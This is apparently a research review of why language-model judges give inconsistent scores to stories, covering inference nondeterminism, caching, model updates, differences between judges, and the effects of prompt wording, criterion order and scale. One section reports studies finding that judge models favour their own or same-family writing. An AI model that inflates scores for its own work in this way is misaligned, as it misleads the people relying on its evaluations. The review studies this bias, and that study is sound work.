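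In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models each score a company chatbot's answers ten times, on a scale from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave most answers 1 for accuracy, but it gave a few answers 0 in some sessions and 1 in others. Competing readings of an answer could produce this pattern, but Lau didn't check whether the reasons the model wrote changed along with the scores.

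### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt should then produce the same reply every time, but commercial services often return different replies.

The main technical account of this problem is Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025. The problem begins because computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. A computer that kept only three digits would add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and get 100, because it would round 100.4 down both times. If it added the two small numbers first, it would round 100.8 up to 101.

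Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a language model, 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result every time. This is evidence against a common explanation for the differences, which was that graphics chips do many additions at once and combine the results in whatever order they finish.

The order of the additions changes because of other users' requests. A service processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the programs that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The same model can therefore add the same numbers in a different order when it processes the same prompt again. Other kinds of chips have this problem too, according to a passage Willison (2025) quotes from the article.

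Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most probable token stays the most probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. A tiny change can then reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterward may be different. In Thinking Machines' experiment, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, according to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* reports that all 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and 8 another. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found a similar pattern in thousands of replies from OpenAI's service, which diverged rarely and at only a few positions when the seed was fixed to make the random draws repeat.

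Another source of variation is the mixture-of-experts design used in many large models. Each token passes through only some of the model's subnetworks, or experts, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the other requests in a batch can affect which experts are used.

Software can prevent the rounding differences by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-8B gave identical output in 1,000 runs with this method, with a slowdown of about 61.5 percent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. This version also lets users fix the seed, so replies repeat exactly even at higher temperatures. Researchers can use these tools when they run an open model themselves, but they can't install them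 on a company's servers.

Setting the temperature to 0 steadies some models' scores more than others'. In Lau's study, the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores fell almost to zero, and GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's scores became clearly steadier. The variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores hardly changed, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature 0 than at 1.

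Some newer models don't let users change the temperature. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna at temperature 1, the only value it accepts, and their other text-writing judges at 0.

Even where temperature 0 makes a model's judgements repeatable, it doesn't make them more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original article, and compared the labels with human ones. Qwen3-32B's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of summary, was 79.4 percent in a typical single run, 79.2 percent with sampling turned off and 80.6 percent with a majority vote of three runs. For all three models, turning sampling off was about as accurate as a single run with sampling on, while a majority vote gained between 1 and 2.5 points.

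### Clear verdicts and near ties

The same random process adds much more noise to some items than to others. Suppose a judge model can answer only "A" or "B" to say which of two stories is better. At temperature 1, the probability of its usual verdict is 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the gap between the two answers' logits.

| Gap between logits | Probability of the usual verdict | Chance that two sessions disagree | Chance that a majority of 11 sessions gives the usual verdict |
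|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | over 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.04 | over 0.99 |

Every row uses the same model, temperature and instructions, but a researcher would call the judge reliable at a gap of 4 and little better than a coin toss at a gap of 0.2. When a model scores a single story, the near tie is between two scores or between two ways to open the critique.

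Rao and Callison-Burch's study shows this with real data. One of their judges, Jev, is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It checked 121 chemistry answers against lists of criteria, 819 checks in all, in five passes. About 3 percent of the verdicts changed at least once, all on checks where the average probability of "met" was between 0.4 and 0.6.

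The probabilities changed far more often than the verdicts, which changed only on checks that were already close to a tie. Depending on the question's wording, only 4 to 36 percent of the checks returned exactly the same probability in all five passes. All five passes used the same version of the model, so an update can't explain the changes. Jev doesn't sample words, though, and a judge that writes a critique has more chances to vary. GPT-5.6 Luna, which does write, gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 checks from other kinds of text, mostly dialogue, essays and chatbot answers.

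Similar evidence comes from fiction. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train a small model to write long stories, showed Gemini 3 Flash pairs of stories twice, in opposite orders. When the model had scored the two stories less than 5 points apart, it chose the same one both times in 58 percent of cases. When the scores were more than 60 points apart, it did so in 99 percent. Because the order changed, these figures combine session noise with any preference for the story shown first or second.

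### How often verdicts flip

*The Coin Flip Judge?* is the most detailed repeat test of pairwise judging. Yagubyan gave two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each. The average flip rate was 13.6 percent, but few pairs were close to that average, and the median flip rates for the two judges were only 4 and 6 percent. Each judge had flip rates above 20 percent on 8 pairs. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10.

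A single session gave the same verdict as the majority of all 50 sessions 86.6 percent of the time. Raising that agreement to 95 percent took a majority vote over 11 sessions on average, but the number needed varied widely between pairs. Three sessions were enough for the 14 steadiest pairs, while 15 sessions reached only 90 percent agreement for the other 15 pairs.

The two judges were sometimes unsteady on different tasks. GPT-4o-mini was completely steady on the two ethics questions, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27 percent on them. The three writing tasks were among the less steady ones, but the two roleplay tasks, which are also close to fiction, had flip rates below 5 percent. With so few tasks of each kind, these differences may be due to chance.

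Both judges were small models of an older generation, so the figures may be too high for current ones. Yagubyan also made the test deliberately hard by choosing pairs of answers that were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Stories that differed clearly in quality would probably produce fewer flips.

The test also shuffled which answer came first, so some flips may come from the order of the answers. This matters most at temperature 0, where flip rates fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching, but one pair still had a flip rate of 50 percent. If these runs also shuffled the answers, a judge that always chose whichever answer came first would produce that rate without any randomness of its own.

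### Why self-agreement looks poor in one study and excellent in another

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each and found that each model's judgments often changed between runs. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the models labelled summaries, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie. Even the steadiest model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the conversations.

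Rajendhran and colleagues found almost the opposite for fiction. When GPT-5.4 scored 20 stories three times with each of two scoring guides, and 9 stories three times with a third, the intraclass correlations were between 0.973 and 0.987. GPT-5.4's interface has no setting for temperature or seed, so the sessions had the usual randomness.

The choice of model probably explains part of the gap. GPT-5.4 is much newer than the open models and reasoned before scoring. Alpha also differed widely between models in Haldar and Hockenmaier's own results, where Llama 3.1 had 0.33 and Qwen3-32B had 0.79 on the same summaries.

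Consistency also depends on the task. Qwen3-32B's alpha fell to 0.56 when it compared conversations. When a model must choose one of three verdicts, a small change in its judgment becomes a complete disagreement. GPT-5.4 instead scored each story on roughly a dozen or more aspects, and the researchers combined the results, so an error on one aspect could partly cancel an error on another.

The third reason is the choice of stories, since a wide range of quality raises the intraclass correlation. Rajendhran and colleagues deliberately selected stories from the whole range, from failed output with scores below zero to the best work of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the first scoring guide, which ran from −180 to 105, a story's three scores had an average standard deviation of 8.3 points. This variation within stories made up 2.6 percent of the total variance, which implies a standard deviation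 of about 50 points between stories. If the standard deviation between stories had been only 10 points, the same noise would have produced an intraclass correlation of about 0.59.

Two sessions of GPT-5.4 would typically give the same story scores about 9 points apart on that scale. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree on the order of each pair of items, averaged 0.864 between sessions. If there were no tied scores, about 13 of the 190 pairs of stories changed order between sessions, even though the stories differed so much in quality. Rajendhran and colleagues report only the average noise, so we can't tell from their result whether some stories were scored more steadily than others.

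### Stored replies and changing models

A judge can also look steadier than it is when a service answers a repeated request with a stored copy of its earlier reply, as happened at first in Anand's study. Repeat tests are most at risk because they send identical requests on purpose.

Partial caching is harder to notice because it lowers the variance without bringing it to zero. If one of three sessions is a copy of another, the expected variance falls by a third. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main run, twelve of GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts were cached replies from an earlier test. The researchers bypassed the cache for the repeat test.

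Identical critiques are much better evidence of caching than identical scores. A steady model may well give a story 8 out of 10 twice without caching. But if two sessions have a 90 percent chance of choosing the same token at each step, the chance that they write the same 100 tokens is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. The models in Otsuka's study wrote comments as well as scores, so comparing Notebook LM's seven sets of comments could show whether its perfect consistency came from caching.

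A company can update a model without changing its name, so two sessions a month apart may not use the same model. Scale AI, which tests AI systems for businesses, found that the results of identical evaluations changed by as much as 10 to 15 percent from one day to the next. It attributes the changes to updates by the providers and the effect of batches on mixture-of-experts models. However, that figure may include a good deal of ordinary session noise, because there is no comparison with repeats on the same day.

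Requests to the same model can also go to different providers, the companies that run it. Rao and Callison-Burch used DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to providers, and OpenRouter spread many of their requests over 11 of them. Providers may run the same open model with different prompt formats, or store its numbers with fewer digits to save memory, and either difference can change the scores.

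Otsuka's seven sessions all took place on one day, so they contain little or none of this variation between dates. Averaging them removes some of the randomness in a model's replies. But if they all used the same version of the model, any peculiarity of that version remains in the average, and more sessions on the same day wouldn't remove it.

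## Why do different models disagree about the same story?

Averaging a model's scores over many sessions removes most of the chance variation, but the averages of different models can still be far apart. One model may score every story lower than the others do (severity) or use more of the scale (spread). Models may also give high scores to different qualities in a story, and would then rank the same ten stories in different orders. Only this last difference is a disagreement about the stories themselves, but all three add to the variance of the raw scores.

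### Severity and spread

Some models score much more harshly than others. In Sunkavalli's study, 12 models' average scores for the same Portuguese essays spanned 219 points on a 1000-point scale. On the four sets of English essays, the gap between the harshest and most generous of 11 models was 15 to 33 percent of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent. Eleven judges will usually have a wider gap than two, but even after allowing for this, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

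Correlations with human scores didn't reveal any of this. All 12 models had similar correlations on the Portuguese essays, between 0.47 and 0.56. Similar correlations don't even show that the models ranked the essays alike, because two models that each correlate at 0.5 with human scores can correlate with each other anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Sunkavalli's variance figures imply that two models' scores typically correlated at about 0.7.

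Severity moves all of a model's scores equally, but spread moves scores more the farther they are from the model's average. Suppose a wide model and a narrow model both average 70 and put five stories in the same order, but the narrow model places each story only 40 percent as far from 70 as the wide model does. The last two columns show what happens if the narrow model also scores every story 10 points higher.

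| Story | Wide model | Narrow model | Variance | Generous narrow model | Variance with wide model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 40 | 58 | 81.0 | 68 | 196.0 |
| 2 | 65 | 68 | 2.3 | 78 | 42.3 |
| 3 | 75 | 72 | 2.3 | 82 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 80 | 74 | 9.0 | 84 | 4.0 |
| 5 (best) | 90 | 78 | 36.0 | 88 | 1.0 |

When the two models' averages are equal, story 1, the weakest, has about 36 times the variance of the two stories near the middle. Someone who saw only the variances might conclude that story 1 is controversial, even though both models rank it last of the five.

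When the compressed model is also generous, the two models agree exactly on any story that the wide model scores at 86.7. The best story then has almost no variance, and the average ones no longer look steady. A panel that combines strict, wide-ranging models with generous, compressed ones will therefore disagree most about weak stories. Differences in spread could explain why Otsuka's lower-scored stories varied more, though that pattern may be chance.

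Z-scores would remove all the variance in this example, but they wouldn't remove all of it between real models. When Sunkavalli adjusted the models' scores using a sample of human-scored essays, the differences in severity disappeared but the disagreements about particular essays remained.

### Disagreement that rescaling doesn't remove

Differences in severity and spread don't fully explain why the models in *MÖVE* disagreed. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 scored 200 German texts on each of several measures, such as whether an answer was faithful to its source. Krippendorff's alpha, which falls when judges use different levels of the scale, was between 0.42 and 0.68. The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the texts, so it would have been close to 1 if the models had differed only in severity and spread. It was between 0.43 and 0.68, almost the same as alpha.

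Session noise doesn't explain the low agreement either, since the standard deviation between judges was two to four times the standard deviation between repeated runs of one judge. But the repeated runs all used GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and the ratio would probably have been smaller at an ordinary temperature.

The researchers also read the texts on which the judges disagreed most. On faithfulness, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest of the three scores for 90 percent of the texts, and its average was 0.823, compared with 0.898 for Mistral-Large-3. Its scores were lower because it applied a stricter rule. It marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, while Llama accepted links that a reader could infer.

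A rule like this lowers only the scores of texts that depend on inference. If something similar happens with fiction, a story that never states why a character leaves home might lose points with one model but not another, while a story that states everything explicitly would get similar scores from both. No one has checked this with the three models in *MÖVE*, which are fairly old.

### Do models notice different things or weigh them differently?

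Two models might disagree about a story because only one finds its prose vivid. They might also agree that the prose is vivid and the plot thin, but disagree about which matters more. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first difference perception and the second prioritization, and tries to measure them separately.

The researchers gave 21 judge models 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public data sets, which covered chatbot conversations, summaries and instruction following. Each judge chose the better response in each pair. In separate requests, it chose which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and creativity. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, with the responses in opposite orders, which took 182.7 million requests in total. The judges ranged from a tiny Qwen model to the very large Kimi K3 and included no GPT,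 Claude or Gemini models.

Two judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9 percent when they chose the same winner. For one pair of responses giving advice about a home workout, the judges split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 rated response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated response A more insightful.

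The 85.9 percent figure leaves out the two smallest judges, which tended to pick whichever response came second. More importantly, it includes only comparisons in which each judge gave the same clear answer in both orders, which happened in 22 percent of cases. When the researchers used a single reading of each attribute, agreement fell to 69.5 percent. When they counted "no clear difference" as an answer, the judges agreed slightly less about attributes than about winners (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.425 for attributes and 0.491 for winners). So the judges mostly agreed about differences that were obvious to both, but often disagreed about whether there was a difference.

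Some of the attributes are relevant to fiction. The table shows how often judges agreed on them when they had chosen different winners.

| Attribute | Agreement | Comparisons where both judges gave a clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 93.8% | 16.3% |
| Creativity | 92.1% | 19.3% |
| Storytelling quality | 92.0% | 12.9% |
| Originality | 81.9% | 23.8% |
| Coherence | 79.3% | 29.1% |
| Fluency | 73.7% | 13.9% |
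| Originality of phrasing | 69.1% | 22.2% |
| Internal consistency | 60.3% | 5.7% |

The high figure for storytelling quality probably overstates how well these judges would agree about two real stories. In general chatbot data, one response may contain an anecdote and the other none, which makes the comparison easy. The lower agreement on phrasing is more worrying for fiction, where style matters more. Across all 21 judges, agreement was also lower on the attributes that most influenced verdicts, at 76.8 percent for the most influential quarter and 87.1 percent for the least influential.

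To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's choice of winner from its attribute comparisons:

**probability of choosing A = σ(*b* + *w₁d₁* + *w₂d₂* + … + *w₈₇d₈₇*)**

Here *d* is +1 if A has more of an attribute, −1 if B does, and 0 if there is no clear difference. The weight *w* is how strongly that attribute affects the judge's choice, *b* is a general leaning toward A or B, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The weights describe the pattern of a judge's choices and may not match how the judge reaches them.

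Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986 when estimated from separate halves of the data. But the weights of two different judges correlated at only 0.609 on average. In a simulation where all the judges had the same true weights, estimation error lowered the average correlation only to 0.944, so it can't explain most of the difference between judges.

The researchers then replaced each judge's attribute comparisons with the majority's and estimated the weights again. The weights still differed from judge to judge, with an average correlation of 0.575, and they predicted the judges' choices about as accurately as before (82.0 percent, compared with 82.2). This is the study's best evidence that judges have different priorities, because every judge's weights were now estimated from the same attribute comparisons.

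Perception still matters, though. Cao and colleagues also kept a judge's weights and gave it another judge's attribute comparisons, which lowered the accuracy of the predictions from 82.2 to 73.9 percent. Swapping the weights instead lowered it only to 79.9 percent. They warn that the two swaps aren't equally large changes, so the results don't show which cause is more important.

When two judges agreed on every attribute that was clear to both, and there were at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time. When they disagreed on at least one, the rate was 21.8 percent. Some of the 14.5 percent may be session noise, since each judge chose its winner only once. The 14.5 percent rate also falls to 7.5 percent when the minimum is raised to 40 attributes, although this leaves a different and probably easier set of pairs.

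### Which stories should split the models?

If models have different priorities, they should disagree most about stories that are strong in some ways and weak in others. Suppose a model's score for a story works like this:

**score = level + spread × weighted average of the story's qualities**

The level reflects severity, and the weights add up to 1. Take two models with the same level and spread, and suppose that they care only about prose and plot and agree on how good each one is. Then:

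**difference between their scores = difference in their weights on prose × (prose − plot)**

Suppose model A puts 70 percent of its weight on prose and 30 percent on plot, and model B does the reverse. If both models rate a story's prose at 90 and its plot at 50, the story gets 78 from A and 62 from B. The 16-point gap is the difference in weights, 0.4, times the 40-point difference between the prose and plot ratings. If both models rate the prose and the plot at 70, the story gets 70 from each, as it would with any other choice of weights.

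A uniformly excellent or terrible story should therefore get similar scores from models with very different tastes. This prediction applies to z-scores, because differences in how widely models spread their scores would hide the agreement in the raw scores.

It also assumes that the models agree about the qualities themselves. A story could be even in quality and still get different scores from different models if one reads the ending as restrained and another reads it as unfinished.

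Cao and colleagues' data make the prediction plausible, but they come from general responses, and the study doesn't test whether uneven responses split the judges more than even ones. Otsuka's study can't test this either, because its models gave each story a single score. To test the prediction on fiction, researchers would need to score qualities such as prose, plot and character separately, then check whether the stories with the most uneven scores had the most variance between models.

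Such a test could easily mislead if one request asked for all the separate scores. A judge's overall impression tends to pull its scores for different qualities together, which researchers call a halo effect, so every story would look more even than it is. In Sunkavalli's essays, scoring each quality in a separate request halved this effect.

### Models trained to have different characters

*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) is the closest experiment with fiction. It compared judge models trained to have different characters, meaning different dispositions and values, and found that a judge's character changed its scores for the same stories.

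Commercial models differ in many ways at once, so Otsuka couldn't test whether training had shaped the six models' tastes. Garg's experiment deliberately varied the models' character, so it is better evidence that training can change how a model scores fiction. Companies now train their models' characters deliberately, and they aim for different ones.

Training a model to be warm could shift its scores in several ways. The model might add, say, five points to every story, which would raise its scores without changing its ranking of the stories. Or it might score warm stories higher and cold ones lower. Only in that second case would the model's character help explain why some stories get less steady scores than others.

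### Families and new versions

Models from one company often share training data and methods, which may give them similar tastes. Cao and colleagues list the three attributes with the largest positive weights for each judge. For all four Qwen models with at least 27 billion parameters, these were calibration (whether a response is as confident as it should be), quality of strategy and following instructions. One of Google's Gemma 4 models had the same three, so this strong resemblance is not unique to the Qwen family.

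Among other Gemma models, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. The two also differ slightly in size, but the example is still a reason not to assume that a new version will judge like the old one.

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and severity changed in all five. The largest change was 133 points out of 1000, more than half of the 219-point range across all 12 models. Replacing a judge with its successor can therefore change severity almost as much as switching to a competitor's model.

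It's less clear whether the new versions also ranked the essays differently. In four of the five pairs, agreement with human scores changed along with severity. But weighted kappa, the measure of agreement, also changes when a model's average score moves toward or away from the human average, so a change in severity alone could produce this result. All the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock service, and changes in how Amazon ran them may have caused some of the shifts.

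Researchers can't always go back to the old version to check. Amazon's service withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

### When a judge scores its own writing

Many studies use language models to judge stories that language models wrote, so some judges may be scoring their own work. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier studies in which models rated their own writing higher than other models'. Some of this preference may be deserved, since a model that writes better stories should score them higher. But the paper also notes that models' bias toward their own judgments, and toward those of models from the same family, remained after researchers accounted for quality.

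Models may disagree about a story partly because each favors writing like its own. *Manipulating self-preference in LLMs* reports that the better a model is at recognizing its own writing, the more it favors that writing. A comment on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests a mechanism that doesn't require recognition. To grade an answer, a judge in effect has to answer the question itself, and two copies of one model are more likely to give the same answer. According to The Decoder, judge models also tend to favor other models that make similar errors, which fits this explanation. Stories have no correct answer, but a model that tends to write quiet endings may also score them higher.

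A 2026 study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability doesn't reduce self-preference and can make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Other studies found less evidence of self-preference. *MÖVE* included 40 outputs from each of its three judges and found no statistically significant self-preference on any measure, though a sample of 40 could easily miss a small bias. All three judges gave Mistral-Large-3's outputs the highest scores for factual correctness, so the high scores Mistral gave its own outputs seem to have been deserved. Garg's experiment, which used stories, unlike *MÖVE*, found that judges slightly favored stories from their own character or model family. Sharing a family didn't help a judge recognize the character of the model that wrote a story.

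Self-preference would make scores less steady for some stories than for others, because it raises only one judge's score. Suppose six models otherwise agree about a story, but the one that wrote it adds 6 points. The between-model variance is then 6² × 1/6 × 5/6 = 5. If a second judge from the same family also adds 6 points, the variance is 8. The raw variances in Otsuka's study averaged about 55, so a bias of this size would be a small part of variation on that scale.

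## How much of the variation comes from the instructions, the scale and the order of the stories?

A difference in taste between two models affects their scores only if the prompt leaves room for it, so some of the disagreement between models depends on how the prompt is written. No overall figure exists for how much the prompt contributes to variation in story scores, but in one experiment, reordering the criteria alone moved stories' average scores by a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

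The effect of such a shift on a story's variance depends on whether the researcher varies the design. If the order of the stories changes between sessions, its effect shows up as within-model variance and mostly averages out. A fixed order instead shifts each model's average for the story, which adds between-model variance if the models react differently.

### Vague criteria

Criterion ambiguity is vagueness in the prompt about what the judge should assess. A prompt to rate "overall literary quality" is very ambiguous, because the judge must decide how much prose, plot and originality count. The question "Does the ending resolve the stated conflict?" is much less ambiguous, because the judge has to decide what counts as resolving the conflict but not how to weigh the ending against anything else.

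In the earlier example, two models gave the same story 78 and 62 only because they weighted its prose and plot differently. If the prompt had asked only about the plot, both would have given it 50. A vague criterion can therefore make scores less steady for stories of uneven quality than for others.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) suggests measuring this kind of ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply a rule to concrete cases. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* did something similar with five judge models, 5,000 real chatbot scenarios and 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. On 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that ambiguity comes both from how a rule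 is written and from how it is applied. The question about the ending is clear for most stories, but hard to apply to one that never states its conflict.

The wording of a prompt can matter even when the task stays the same. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey describes a test at the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, in which a model ranked haiku through many pairwise comparisons. When only the comparison prompt changed, the ranking changed too, with a "crossover score" of 66 (lower scores mean more stable rankings). Padolsey gives no crossover score for two runs with the same prompt, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the change.

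### One score or several

Asking for several specific scores reduces the vagueness, but a judge may apply a criterion differently when it scores others at the same time. In Padolsey's tests, one model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored only clarity, and 4 when it also scored other criteria.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, by Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, reports a shift in the opposite direction. Their judge models checked chatbot replies against OpenAI's published rules for its models. One reply told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against regulated advice when it checked only that rule, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules at once. When judgments were inconsistent, the models were almost always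 more lenient with the full list, and every model became less consistent as more rules were added. Clearer rules and further training improved consistency, but prompts for structured reasoning didn't reliably help.

A long checklist for fiction might likewise lead a judge to excuse a weak ending, which would raise scores only for stories with weak endings. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Princeton judges gave one verdict on the whole list, while judges of fiction usually score each criterion separately.

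The order of the criteria also affects the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score 96 human-written stories from HANNA, a collection with human ratings, on six criteria such as coherence, empathy and surprise. They rotated the order of the criteria and compared each criterion's average score at different positions in the list. Position made a statistically significant difference in 34 of 36 tests.

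In a separate experiment, the models scored one criterion at a time by choosing from a list of five scores, each with a description, and the researchers rotated the order of the list. A model with no preference for any position would choose each one 20 percent of the time.

| Judge model | Average gap between best and worst place for a criterion | Largest gap | Chose the first score listed | Chose the last score listed |
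|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 | 0.77 | 21.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 17.4% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.68 | 21.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 13.9% | 29.3% |

Different models prefer different places in the list of scores, so a fixed order can make them disagree about a story even if they read it the same way. Telling them to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced this preference by about a third. Raising the temperature didn't reduce it, and repeating one fixed order ten times barely brought the scores closer to human ones. Averaging over different orders worked better for the strongly biased models, and three orders gave about two thirds of the benefit of ten.

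### Why averaging over criteria steadies a score

*Making LLM Graders Consistent*, a post about grading poems, recommends having a model score each poem on a dozen or two fixed criteria, ideally in separate requests, and averaging the scores. It argues that the average will be steadier than a single overall score even if the criteria are somewhat arbitrary.

The reason is that random errors partly cancel. If each of *m* criterion scores has a noise variance of σ², and the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of ρ, then:

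**noise variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / *m*)**

Suppose the score on each criterion varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of 12 such scores has a standard deviation of 2.9 points if their errors are uncorrelated. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is 7.4 points, and adding more criteria would barely lower it. Errors are likely to be correlated when one reply contains all the scores, which is a good reason to request each score separately.

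The formula doesn't account for whether the criteria are good, so a judge could score the length of a story's title with perfect consistency. Averaging scores on poor criteria can also shrink the real differences between stories. If the criteria are unrelated, a story that does well on one may do badly on another, and the averages move toward the middle. When the errors are unrelated too, the real differences shrink by the same factor as the noise, so the ranking is no steadier than before. Averaging helps a ranking when good stories tend to do well on most of the criteria.

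It also means the researcher sets the weights instead of the models. If both models in the earlier example score prose at 90 and plot at 50, and the researcher averages the two equally, the story gets 70 from each. The 16-point disagreement disappears, even though the models would still weight plot differently if they had to give a single score. Differences in severity remain, as do differences in how highly each model rates the prose.

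### Shared notes and repeated rounds

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, tried to remove that last kind of difference. In their system, CreaEval, one model reads a text and writes notes on how well the text meets each criterion. The judge models then score the notes without seeing the text.

The main test used 200 answers to a six-step exercise in creative problem-solving. Qwen3.6-plus wrote the notes, and four models scored the answers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus itself. The researchers calculated the variance of the four judges' scores for each answer. The example they highlight is whether an answer had applied its own criteria correctly, one of the less subjective parts of the exercise. There, the variance was consistently lower with shared notes than with the other methods.

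The scores also moved closer to human ones, so the judges weren't just agreeing on something irrelevant. Agreement with two human raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.64 with the notes and 0.24 when the judges scored the answers directly. On a smaller test with creative stories, agreement was 0.71 with the notes and 0.36 without.

But shared notes hide some disagreement. If the notes call an ending unresolved, all four judges will score it as unresolved, even though they might have read it differently themselves. The variation is then in the notes, and would show up only if several models wrote them. Wang and colleagues tried other note-writers, and agreement with the human raters stayed above 0.6 in every combination. That is reassuring about the average, but scores for individual texts could still have changed a good deal.

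*SAGE* instead had GPT-5-mini score 100 short stories from 1 to 5 on cultural, emotional and philosophical criteria in five rounds, reviewing its own earlier answers for bias and weak evidence. The paper reports 98.8 percent convergence, where a score converged if it changed by less than 0.3 between the fourth and fifth rounds of the same run. This doesn't measure agreement between sessions. By the fifth round, the model had access to its earlier scores, and the fourth-round instructions had been to adjust its confidence but not the scores. A new session could start with a different score and converge just as smoothly on another result. The 0.3 threshold is also generous, since the famous stories' emotional scores had a standard deviation of only 0.31.

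The paper also reports that a second evaluator's scores were within half a point of this process's scores more than 94 percent of the time. But the second evaluator was the same model, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it was given the first one's output. Another result raises doubts about what the scores measure. When the model was given only a story's title and author, its average scores were within 0.05 of those it gave when it had the text, even though a fifth of the stories were machine-written and had no critical reputation to draw on.

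### Coarse and fine scales

A model can judge the same item differently when the scale changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, then converted the scores to a common range. On moral questions, each model's scores agreed closely across the three scales, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.96. On open-ended chatbot questions, the average was 0.74, with a small Mistral model at only 0.48. The models ran at temperature 1, so some of the mismatch is probably ordinary variation between sessions.

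A coarse scale also makes a story's variance depend on where the story falls between two scores. Suppose a judge's opinion of every story varies between sessions by the same amount, a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the judge must round to a whole number. A story that the judge rates 4.0 on average before rounding gets a 4 every time. One that averages 3.5 gets a 3 in half the sessions and a 4 in the rest, a standard deviation of 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 100, both stories would have a standard deviation of about 2 points.

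A finer scale doesn't guarantee finer judgments, because models may use only part of it. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) points out that when scores fall in a narrow range, they show only large differences in quality. In Xu and colleagues' tests, most models' preference for certain places on the list was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine.

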